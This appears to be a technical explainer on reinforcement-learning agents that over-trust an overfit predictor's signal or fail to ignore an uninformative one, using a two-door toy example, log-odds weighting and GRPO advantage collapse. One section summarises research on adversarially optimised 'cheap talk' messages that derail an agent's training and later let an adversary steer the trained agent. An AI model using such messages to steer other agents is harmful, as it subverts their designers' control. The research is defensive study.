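# Shortcut reliance in reinforcement-learning agents given an overfit or uninformative predictor

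## An agent that also sees a predictor's output

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought reward. Designers often add the output of a separately trained model to the agent's raw observations. For example, a robot may receive an object detector's output along with the camera image, and a game-playing agent may receive another network's forecast of the next few frames. The separately trained model is called an *auxiliary predictor*. Its output, as the agent sees it, is the *signal*, and the rest of the observation is the agent's *own evidence*.

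Showing the agent an auxiliary predictor's output can go wrong in two ways. The predictor may be far more accurate during the agent's training than afterwards, so that the agent learns to follow it and neglect its own evidence. Or the output may be worthless from the start, and the agent has to learn to disregard it.

In a toy example that covers both cases, an agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a prize. It sees a blurred photograph of the scene, from which a careful viewer could pick the correct door about 80% of the time. It also sees one bit, "left" or "right", from a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into classes). The classifier uses a second photograph, taken from another angle, which the agent never sees. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it finds the prize and 0 if not. The percentages in this example are invented.

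### States, policies and returns

The *state* is the complete situation, including where the prize is. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here the photograph and the bit. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual formal model for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of *actions*, a set of observations, a rule for how the state changes after an action, a *reward* function, and a function that produces the observation from the state. A *policy*, written π(a | o), assigns a probability to each action a given the observation o.

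The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, a single run from start to finish. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less. The aim is a policy π that maximises the expected discounted return, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives as J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. In the two-door example an episode lasts one step, so J(π) is the share of episodes in which the agent opens the right door.

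This makes the example effectively a classification problem. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the general conversion, which gives the agent one action for each class. Normally the conversion loses information, because a reward indicates only how good the chosen action was, not which action would have been best. With two doors and one prize, no information is lost, since a reward of 0 for the left door means the prize was behind the right one.

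The number of different situations the agent trains on matters. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard protocol for Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, as training on 200 fixed levels and then testing on the full range. A *training context* is one distinct level, scene, task or question, and an agent may play millions of episodes on 200 of them. Suppose the two-door agent trains on 1,000 scenes.

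Training usually uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters to raise expected return. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes these methods as the most common in the later training stages of large language models. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips its objective to discourage large policy changes in a single update. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, making above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

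Neither method's update depends on why an attempt succeeded. If the agent opened the right door because the bit indicated that door, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced that choice. If every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, each attempt's reward equals the group average, so the reward provides no further training signal for reading the photograph.

### Where a predictor can enter

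Reinforcement learning can use a trained predictor as an input to the policy, as an extra training loss, or as the source of the reward. This section covers predictors used as inputs.

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to forecast the next frames of a game, froze its weights, and gave the policy an encoding of its forecasts. The policy also received the output of a separate path that processed only the real observation. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, this agent solved 85% of levels. A standard agent without forecasts solved less than 60%, and a larger version of it solved 70%.

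When prediction serves as an extra training loss, the agent's own network has to predict something in addition to choosing actions, and the prediction error shapes its internal features. The policy need not receive the predicted quantity as an input. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) tested scene depth both as an input and as a prediction target for agents in 3D mazes. Depth helped more as a prediction target. Because the depth came from the game engine and was correct, the comparison shows how well agents learn but doesn't test whether they trust a predictor too much. The field calls such targets "auxiliary tasks", a term easily confused with "auxiliary predictor". *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there are no theoretical guarantees that these tasks help the main objective.

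In robot learning, a predictor can also supply the reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a classifier trained to recognise success from images, which were collected by steering a robot through each task by hand and pressing a button whenever it succeeded. A mistake by a reward classifier rewards the agent for the wrong outcome, whereas a mistaken *input* leaves the reward correct. An agent that follows a wrong bit opens an empty door and gets 0, so training can in principle teach it not to rely on the predictor too much. That correction fails if the predictor is almost never wrong on the training scenes.

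### Memorised answers

A predictor can reach that state by overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the standard quantities. A classifier's *empirical error* is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its *true risk* is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The *generalization gap* is the difference between the two, and a model overfits when it fits its training data very well but generalises much less well. A prediction is *in-sample* if the example comes from the predictor's own training data and *held-out* otherwise. An *overfit predictor* is far more accurate in-sample than held-out.

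Telling whether a predictor is overfit requires comparing its training accuracy with its held-out accuracy. A perfect training score is not enough, because large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, the "benign interpolation" of the title.

The extreme case is a network trained on random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced all the labels in standard image datasets with random ones, and several networks still reached zero training loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the test error with fully random labels as 90%, so such a network does no better on new images than guessing among the ten classes.

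Suppose the two-door classifier has already trained on the same 1,000 scenes that the agent will train on. It might be right on 99% of those scenes but only 60% of new ones. The agent sees only in-sample predictions during training and only held-out predictions afterwards.

The agent can also memorise by itself. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes. The agents always reached optimal reward on the training mazes, but their reward on new mazes varied widely and was poor after training on only ten. They could even learn small sets of mazes in which each object had been randomly made good or bad. So a two-door agent that does badly on new scenes may have memorised its photographs and hardly used the bit.

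Telling these apart requires flipping the bit while keeping the photograph the same, and counting how often the agent's choice changes. *Reliance* is how much the agent's actions change under this kind of intervention. *Over-trust* is more reliance than the signal's accuracy after training justifies.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Following the 99% bit looks like a clear case of exploiting a spurious correlation, but that term has several meanings. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test and tend to ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or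 whether using it does harm. A common example is a classifier that separates cows from camels by looking for grass or sand, and so misclassifies a cow in the desert as a camel.

Whether the overfit bit's link to the right door is spurious depends on the definition. On the training scenes the link is causal, because the correct answers shaped the classifier's weights and the weights produce the bit. By the statistical definition, it is therefore arguably not spurious. It is spurious in the sense that matters here, because it does not carry over to new scenes, whose correct answers were never used to train the classifier.

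A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails when a correlation found there no longer holds. This definition is broader than the one in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. In that paper, an overfitting rule fails on new examples from the same source, while a shortcut works on those and fails only on systematically different data. For example, the paper's toy network learned to tell stars from moons by their position, which failed when the shapes appeared elsewhere in the picture.

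The rule "open the door that the bit names" does not fit neatly into these categories. The new scenes come from the same source as the old ones, which suggests overfitting. But the agent's inputs have changed systematically, because the bit's reliability has dropped from 99% to 60%. The agent's rule is also simple and general, and the memorising happened in the classifier rather than in the rule.

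*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a definition that fits better. It splits a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in later use it carries none. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part. If the photograph is the core part and the classifier's bit is the spurious part, the definition fits exactly when the classifier has memorised random labels. It fits only roughly when the bit is still right 60% of the time, because the agent should then give the bit a little weight on new scenes.

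Their experiment also shows that a shortcut can make predictions worse. They trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, then altered the problems to change some of the models' inputs in ways that could not affect the algorithms. The R² of the model with all the inputs fell from 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A model restricted to the unaffected inputs stayed at 0.45, so the additional inputs did more harm than good on the altered problems.

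### Four kinds of signal

The bit at the two doors falls into one of four cases, depending on how accurate the classifier is during and after the agent's training.

| Signal | Right in training | Right on new scenes | Sensible use on new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 90% | Follow it unless the photograph is very clear |
| Noisy but stable | 65% | 65% | Let it decide when the photograph is almost unreadable |
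| Overfit | 99% | 60% | Give it slightly less weight than the noisy bit |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | Ignore it |

Noise alone is fairly harmless if it is the same during and after training. An agent that relies too heavily on a bit that is right 65% of the time loses reward during training, which gives it an incentive to rely on the bit less. Weber and colleagues tested something close to this by giving their Sokoban agent a much worse forecasting network, whose errors accumulated into missing and duplicated objects. The agent did about as well as before, but a simpler planner that estimated the value of each move directly from the forecasts did far worse. Weber and colleagues infer from these scores that the agent can learn to ignore the later, more corrupted parts of each forecast, but they did not measure reliance directly. Their game also generated a new level for every episode, with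 under 0.7% repeats among 40 million, so the forecasts were unlikely to be more accurate in training than later.

Problems arise when the quality of an input changes after training. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) discusses a version of this in clinical prediction models, which can perform worse on new patients when their inputs come from a different measurement protocol or manufacturer than during development. An overfit predictor produces the same kind of change even when the source of the input stays the same.

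Whether a signal is uninformative depends on what else the agent sees. For an agent that also sees a photograph, the bit is uninformative exactly when P(right door | photograph, bit) = P(right door | photograph). This can be true even of a bit that is right 80% of the time, if it only repeats what the photograph already shows. If some photographs are mirror images and the bit reveals which, it can be useful despite agreeing with the right door only half of the time.

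That is why the classifier in the example has its own photograph. If it used the agent's photograph, an agent that could read the photograph perfectly would learn nothing from the classifier's bit. Real agents read imperfectly, and networks tend to favour inputs that are easy to use, so an agent could still rely heavily on the bit.

### Two questions

Whether an agent over-trusts an overfit predictor and whether it can learn to ignore an uninformative one are separate questions, because the training reward favors different behavior in each case. An overfit predictor is accurate on the training data, so the agent earns more reward during training by relying on it. An uninformative predictor doesn't help the agent choose better actions, so the reward favors ignoring it.

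During training, an agent that follows the overfit bit earns 0.99 per episode, while one that reads the photograph earns 0.80. An ideal learner that maximized only training return would therefore rely on the bit too, and its training reward would not reveal a problem. On new scenes, the policy of following the bit earns 0.60, less than an agent that learned to read the photograph without ever seeing the bit. More episodes on the same 1,000 scenes do not help, because they repeat the same misleading evidence. The agent would need scenes that the classifier had not trained on.

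An agent gains nothing by following an uninformative bit, so a policy that ignores it is already optimal in training. If the agent relies on the bit anyway, the cause is the learning process or a chance pattern in the data, and more varied training should in principle remove that reliance. Chance patterns are a concern only when there are few training contexts. If a coin flip fixes the bit once for each of ten scenes, the bit will match the right door in at least eight of them about 5% of the time, and an agent trained on those scenes is in much the same position as one with an overfit predictor. With 1,000 scenes, the bit would practically never match the right door in 80% of them by chance.

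## Theory: how an overfit predictor earns too much trust

When the photograph points to one door and the classifier's bit indicates the other, the agent must choose which to follow. The standard statistical rule for this choice favours an overfit predictor when it is applied to the predictor's record in training, so even an agent that learns perfectly from its rewards trusts the predictor too much.

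### Weighing two cues

A cue is anything that points to one door or the other. Let Y be the right door, with Y = +1 for left and Y = −1 for right, each equally likely. Let x₁ be the door that the photograph suggests and x₂ the door that the bit names, coded the same way, with accuracies c₁ and c₂. Assume that the cues err independently, so that a misleading photograph makes a wrong bit neither more nor less likely. Bayes' rule then gives the odds on the left door:

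P(Y = +1 | x₁, x₂) / P(Y = −1 | x₁, x₂) = (c₁/(1 − c₁))^x₁ × (c₂/(1 − c₂))^x₂

A cue multiplies the odds by c/(1 − c) if it points left and divides them by the same factor if it points right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each cue's weight is the log-odds of its accuracy, w = ln(c/(1 − c)). The agent should open the left door if the sum is positive and the right door if it is negative. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and give a short proof that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

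A cue that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. At 75% accuracy the weight is ln 3, about 1.10, and at 98% it is ln 49, about 3.89. The weight rises steeply near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% adds about as much as going from 60% to 75%. A predictor can gain those last few points of accuracy by memorising its training data.

With only two cues, the one with the larger weight decides every disagreement. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for combining the answers of several language models. A weighted vote beats the best single model only if that model's weight is smaller than the sum of the others, which is impossible with two models. Their rule also covers questions with K possible answers, where the weight becomes ln((K − 1)c/(1 − c)) and the more accurate of two cues still wins. Several weaker cues can together overrule a stronger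 one. For example, a 98% cue multiplies the odds by 49. Three independent 75% cues that agree multiply them by only 27, but four multiply them by 81, which is enough to overrule the 98% cue.

An agent has to learn these accuracies from experience. Berend and Kontorovich analyse the method of putting each expert's observed success rate into the formula, which gives infinite weight to an expert with a perfect record. Their guarantees assume that the record comes from independent trials. In-sample predictions violate that assumption because the classifier was trained on the answers it is predicting, which is a form of target leakage.

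### The two doors with an overfit signal

Now suppose the photograph is right 75% of the time, and the bit is right 98% of the time on the training scenes but only 60% on new ones. The calculations for this example apply the log-odds rule directly and are not from a published source.

On the training scenes, the two cues disagree 26% of the time, and the bit is right in 94% of those cases, so the agent learns to follow it and scores 0.98. On new scenes, the cues disagree 45% of the time, and the bit is right in only a third of those cases. The agent still follows the bit and scores 0.60, but it would have scored 0.75 if it had ignored the bit.

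Training on held-out predictions also gives 0.75. The agent would then see a predicted bit that is right 60% of the time. This bit would have a weight of 0.41 and the photograph a weight of 1.10, so the agent would learn to follow the photograph when the two disagree.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest published precedent, a thought experiment in which a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. If its map-reading succeeds in fewer than 95% of new zoos, peeking would have been better. Unlike the two-door classifier, the map-reader is part of the agent, but the incentive is the same.

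### How the loss depends on the gap

The harm from over-trust does not simply increase with the gap between the signal's two accuracies. The photograph is 75% accurate in every row of this table.

| Signal in training | Signal on new scenes | Gap | Trained agent on new scenes | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 38 points | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 70% | 28 points | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
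| 98% | 80% | 18 points | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 74% | 60% | 14 points | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Overfitting does harm here only if it makes the predictor more accurate than the agent's own evidence in training but less accurate on new scenes. Mild overfitting is therefore enough to do full harm if it lifts the predictor's training accuracy just above that of the evidence. Even a badly overfit predictor is harmless if it is still more accurate than the evidence on new scenes.

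Those sharp jumps arise because every photograph in the example is equally reliable. Real evidence varies, and an agent may be able to tell a clear photograph from a blurred one. Suppose the photographs' reliability spreads evenly from 50% to 100%, which keeps the average at 75%. An agent that trained with a signal of accuracy t follows its photograph only when that photograph's reliability c exceeds t. If the signal's accuracy on new scenes is d, the agent should switch at d instead. For every photograph between the two it loses c − d, so its total loss is

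∫ 2(c − d) dc, from c = d to c = t, which equals (t − d)².

In this version the loss is the square of the gap. At 98% and 60% the loss is 0.144, so the agent scores about 0.62 when it could have scored 0.76. Halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter, so mild overfitting lowers the score only slightly. Held-out training now does slightly better than ignoring the bit, 0.76 against 0.75, because even a 60% signal helps when the photograph is nearly unreadable.

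### Why more training does not expose the fault

With 1,000 training scenes, the bit is wrong on 20, and the photograph is right on about 15 of those. These 15 scenes are the agent's only evidence that it should sometimes go against the bit, however many episodes it plays.

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result, that the best policy for a fixed set of training levels in a game can be worse than another policy on levels in general. They also bound the expected difference between an agent's return on its training levels and its return overall by √(2C²·I/n), which does not include the number of episodes. Here C is the range of possible returns, I is the amount of information the policy carries about the training levels, and n is the number of those levels.

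For the two doors, the bound holds only if the classifier counts as part of the policy, because the information about the training scenes is in the classifier's weights. The simple rule "follow the bit" carries almost none of that information, so applying the bound to the rule alone could wrongly suggest a small gap.

Bertran and colleagues also tested agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. After 256 million frames on 500 levels, their baseline agent averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 in training and 9.05 on new levels. Choosing between the two by training reward would have meant picking the agent that did worse on new levels.

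Adding scenes that the classifier was not trained on helps, but it may take many. If the agent can't distinguish these scenes from the others, it can learn only the bit's average accuracy, which falls below the photograph's 75% only when more than about 61% of the agent's training scenes are new to the classifier. Cross-fitting avoids the need for extra scenes by giving each scene a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

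Some methods for better generalisation would probably not fix this problem. Ghosh and colleagues train several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalise disagreement among them, which improved results on three of four Procgen games. In the two-door case, every policy would receive the output of the same classifier, which is 98% accurate on average across the samples, so they would all learn to follow it, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

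Measurements on the training episodes cannot reveal that the agent trusts the overfit classifier too much. A second classifier that was right on 98% of all scenes would have the same record on the training scenes. The agent's reward, loss curves and errors in predicting reward would also look the same with either classifier, even though following the bit is a mistake only with the overfit one. Flipping the bit on training scenes would measure how much the agent relies on it, but whether that reliance is excessive depends on the classifier's held-out accuracy.

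### Evidence the agent never learns to read

So far, the agent could read its photographs but gave them too little weight. It may also never learn to read them. When every photograph is 75% reliable and the bit is 98% reliable, the best policy in training ignores the photographs, so learning to read them brings no lasting reward. If the bit then disappears, the agent guesses and scores 0.50, while an agent that had learned to read the photographs would score 0.75.

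*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) gives a bound for a similar situation, in which a language model trains with hints and later works without them. Let ρ be the average, over the model's correct attempts with the hint, of the natural log of how many times more probable the hint made each attempt. The success rate without the hint is at least e^(−ρ) times the success rate with it. An agent that follows a correct bit, and guesses when there is none, has ρ = ln 2, so the bound is 1 × ½, which equals the success rate of guessing.

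An agent can fail because it gives evidence the wrong weight or because it doesn't read the evidence, and the two failures need different fixes. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to tell them apart. Its agents had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. In training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's position, but in the test mazes both were always grey. An agent that saw everything fell short of the best possible return by 0.002 in training and by 0.911 in the test mazes, on a scale where the largest possible shortfall is about 1.

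They then froze the part of the network that processes images and retrained only the part that chooses actions, using the test mazes. That recovered 0.647 of the 0.911, so the frozen part had already encoded most of what the agent needed, but the part that chooses actions had not used it correctly. For another agent, whose images hid the door, the same retraining recovered only 0.230 of 0.837 because its image-processing part had learned little beyond colour.

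### When every attempt earns the same reward

GRPO can cut off the learning signal completely. In a group of G attempts at one question, attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant).

If all G rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens whether the attempts are all correct or all wrong. They found it in 28–45% of training batches on mathematics problems, with nothing unusual in the loss or accuracy curves. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a separate training run in which it happened in 53.6% of steps early on and 61.8% late in training.

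None of that work involves a predictor's signal, but the argument extends to one in a few steps. If the signal never changes for a given question and the policy always follows it, all G attempts give the same answer. They all earn a reward of 1 on the 980 scenes where the signal is right and 0 on the 20 where it is wrong. The advantage is zero in both cases, so the agent learns nothing, even from the scenes where following the signal fails.

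He et al. propose tracking the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. This would detect the missing updates, but when every attempt in a group succeeds, it cannot distinguish an agent that read the photograph from one that copied the bit.

The problem is partly specific to GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, so a failure where the estimate was 0.98 still gives a large negative advantage. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler change, giving every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1 regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, a language model trained this way scored 73.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% under a version of the usual group comparison. With groups of eight, the scores were closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%, because larger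 groups more often contain both successes and failures. Larger groups would not help an agent that always follows its signal, because its attempts never differ.

### What exploration changes

Policies in training usually keep some randomness. If the agent departs from the bit with probability q on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G. For groups of eight, that is about 8% when q is 1% and 34% when q is 5%. When the bit is wrong and one of the eight attempts departs from it, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the seven failures get about −0.4 each. This pushes the policy strongly away from the bit on that scene.

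The same arithmetic applies in scenes where the bit is right, but there the lone departure gets the −2.6. These scenes outnumber those where the bit is wrong by 49 to 1, so the agent will not learn from exploration alone to distrust the bit in general. It can learn exceptions that it can recognise, such as scenes where the photograph is clear enough to give the right answer more than 98% of the time. It may also memorise the 20 scenes where the bit is wrong, which raises training reward but doesn't help after training.

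Exploration also tends to decline during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's answers became less random during GRPO training. The drop was larger on prompts like those in training and when the training data were less varied, and successful attempts were its main cause. An agent that keeps succeeding by following its signal would presumably explore less in the same way.

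Once a policy has nearly settled on a wrong choice, recovery is slow. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why for policies that keep a separate score for each action. Each score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so the score of a good action hardly rises if the agent almost never takes it. With two actions, cutting the right one's starting probability from 1% to 0.1% makes recovery take about ten times as long. Actions worse than the current favourite can slow recovery further, because they lower the policy's average reward and so raise the favourite's advantage. In one simulation from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy stayed near a wrong choice for about 8 million updates.

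A bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, made recovery much faster in that simulation. Jin and colleagues found that such a bonus also kept a language model's answers varied, as did loosening the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of an unlikely choice. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can still fail badly in new situations, because it does not depend on how uncertain the agent ought to be. In the two-door example, the agent would randomly depart from the bit no more often on new scenes, where it needs to, than on training scenes.

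### When the assumptions fail

The scores of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.75 hold even if the two cues' errors are correlated. When the photograph and the bit disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Scenes where both are right add equally to both accuracies, so the more accurate cue must be right in more of the disagreements. This assumes that neither cue's accuracy depends on which door is right.

With more cues, correlation between their errors can make a large difference. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that when errors share a common cause, adding more predictors does not reduce the error to zero. By the paper's formula, if cues are each right 75% of the time and the hidden variables behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of them combined would still be wrong about 17% of the time. Four such cues with independent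 errors could overrule a signal that is right 98% of the time if they agreed. But an agent whose many cues all come from one blurred photograph would still follow the signal on most scenes.

The example also assumes that the photograph is as useful in training as it is later. If an agent memorises its 1,000 photographs, as the maze agents of Zhang and colleagues could memorise their training mazes, the photographs seem perfectly reliable in training. The bit is then no longer more reliable in training than the photographs, and the log-odds rule does not determine which the agent will use. That may depend on which is easier to learn.

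When an agent makes several decisions in a row, a wrong signal can do either less harm or much more. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess an image's label until it was right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. The agent learned to label its training images correctly on the first guess. On new images it often repeated the same wrong guess at every step, although trying the other labels would have worked far better. In the two-door example, an agent that can try again loses only one attempt to a wrong bit if it has learned to switch doors. It can learn this from the 20 training scenes on which a 98%-accurate bit is wrong, but it would have no such scenes if the classifier were perfect on the training set.

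## Theory: can an agent learn to ignore a signal that says nothing?

Training gives an agent no reason to follow an uninformative bit, such as one set by a coin flip. With unlimited data, the agent can provably ignore the bit without losing reward. With limited data and a neural network, it may not learn to do so.

### Why some optimal policy ignores the signal

Let s be the agent's own evidence and m the signal. Suppose for now that s is the complete state, and that the reward and the next state depend only on s and the action a. The optimal action value Q*, the highest expected return available after taking action a, then satisfies

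Q*(s, m, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, m′, a′)],

where s′, m′ and a′ belong to the next step. One way to solve this equation is to start with Q = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side again and again. The first pass gives R(s, a), which does not contain m. Each later pass averages over next states, whose probabilities do not depend on m either, so m never enters. The limit is a function of s and a alone. A policy that picks the best action for each s is therefore optimal among all policies, including those that use the signal.

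Other optimal policies may still use the signal. If both doors hid a prize, following the coin would be as good as any other way of choosing. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which studies tasks split into subtasks, breaks such ties with a fixed order among the actions and proves that the resulting optimal policy depends only on the relevant variables.

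The argument depends on s being the complete state. A classifier's bit never moves the prize, so it has no effect on rewards or transitions even when it is right 90% of the time, but it is still useful because it carries information about something the agent can't see. For an agent with a partial view, the argument therefore applies only if the signal is uninformative as defined earlier and knowing it does not change the odds of any later reward or observation.

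### Which variables may safely be missing

If an agent can ignore a variable without performing worse, a designer can also leave it out. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the most aggressive version, which merges all states that share an optimal action. The merged problem still contains a policy that is optimal in the original one, but the usual guarantee that an agent will find that policy requires a stronger condition. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) states the standard theorem for Q-learning, which estimates Q* from experience. Q-learning reaches the optimum if the omitted details do not change the optimal value of any action, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink suitably.

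Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls missing variables relatively ignorable for an estimate if leaving them out does not change the estimate's expected value. Under Bleile's theorem, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy when the missing variables are relatively ignorable for the action values, even if the remaining observations do not determine what happens next.

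The paper's example is a doctor choosing between chemotherapy and immunotherapy without seeing the patient's genetic markers. If the markers affect how fast the disease progresses but not which treatment works better, the doctor can do without them. But if one mutation makes immunotherapy the better choice, patients with the same symptoms need different treatments, so the missing markers matter. Bleile also ran Q-learning on a grid of four squares with a hidden "mode". The average return was 9.79 when the mode had no effect and 7.06 when one mode reversed the effect of every move.

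Bleile informally describes the condition as holding when the missing variable doesn't change the best action. That is enough for a single decision, because an action that is best for every value of the hidden variable is also best on average, but it is not enough for a sequence of decisions. Suppose two corridors lead to rooms that look identical. The same door is best in both rooms, but it gives a reward of 10 in the left room and 1 in the right one. The right corridor also gives a reward of 1 on the way. A Q-learning agent that cannot tell the rooms apart learns one shared value for them, so it always prefers the right corridor and collects 2 in total instead of 10. The agent doesn't need to know which room it is in to choose the best door, but without that information it chooses the wrong corridor. The stricter condition on action values rules this case out.

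An uninformative signal at the two doors passes either test, so a designer who knew it was uninformative could remove it. The agent has to learn from its rewards that the signal is uninformative.

### Adversarial cheap talk

In game theory, *cheap talk* is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates the vocabulary into reinforcement learning. A "babbling equilibrium", in which messages are unrelated to anything, corresponds to a channel that the agents ignore. "Positive listening" means that messages have a causal effect on the listener's actions, which is close to what reliance measures here.

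*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) examines how much harm uninformative messages can do to a learning agent. It defines a Cheap Talk MDP, an ordinary decision process in which an adversary also appends a message f(s) to the agent's observation of each state s. The function f is deterministic, so the same state always comes with the same message. The adversary can't hide any part of the true observation, change the rewards or the transitions, add randomness, or see the agent's actions or parameters. Since the agent already sees s, the message gives it no new information.

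The first proposition concerns tabular learners, which store a separate entry for every combination of state and message. If the table starts with the same values for every message, the messages cannot affect learning, because each state s only ever appears with the message f(s) and the learner therefore uses exactly one entry per state. That entry starts at the same value whatever the message is, and it receives the same updates as it would without messages.

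The second proposition covers any learner guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every ordinary decision process. Attaching a fixed label to each state only renames the states, so adding messages produces another ordinary decision process with the same best possible return. The learner still reaches that return, but the proposition doesn't limit how long this takes.

Neither result means that the agent has learned to ignore the message. If the message changes after training, the tabular agent looks up an entry it has never updated and acts as it did before training. Its reliance is therefore high by the flipping test, although the messages did no harm during training. An agent can learn that a message is irrelevant only if it sees the same state with different messages. A tabular agent then has to learn each combination of state and message separately, so one random bit doubles the number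 of entries and ten random bits multiply it by 1,024.

Lu and colleagues then trained neural-network agents with PPO on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), and playing a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout (MinAtar Breakout). They optimised some messages to harm the agent's learning and others to help it, and both kinds had the intended effect. In further experiments, messages shown during training made it possible to control the agent with messages after training.

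The harm during training must come from function approximation, the use of a network with shared weights instead of a table. The first proposition holds for any update rule, so tabular PPO would have learned equally well with or without the messages. In a network, the weights that process the message are active in every state. An update in one state changes the agent's behaviour in other states, and the message influences which ones. Helpful messages work through the same weights. They contain no new information, but they can supply a useful feature that the network would otherwise have to compute from the observation.

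These experiments show that a redundant signal can derail a network, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary useless predictor does so, because nobody selects such a predictor's outputs for their effect on the agent's training.

### Where the pressure to ignore comes from

A small calculation shows what an unselected random bit does. It is for illustration and does not come from a published source. Code the photograph's suggestion x and the bit m as +1 for left and −1 for right, and let the agent open the left door with probability σ(ux + wm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights u and w express how strongly the agent follows the photograph and the bit. If the photograph is right 75% of the time and the bit is a coin flip, the expected reward is

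0.25 + 0.25 × [σ(u + w) + σ(u − w)].

With u = 2, the agent earns 0.690 if w = 0 and 0.671 if w = 1, so training pushes w towards zero. With u = 0, the agent has not yet learned to read its photograph and earns 0.5 whatever w is, so its average update does not push w in either direction. Any weight the random bit has gained by chance can stay until the agent learns to use the photograph. The agent's ability to ignore a useless signal therefore depends partly on how easy the useful evidence is to learn.

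### Many useless inputs

Later experiments add useless inputs that no adversary has optimised. Most use SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard training algorithm, on simulated robots that observe their own joint positions and speeds. The results range from mild losses to complete failure.

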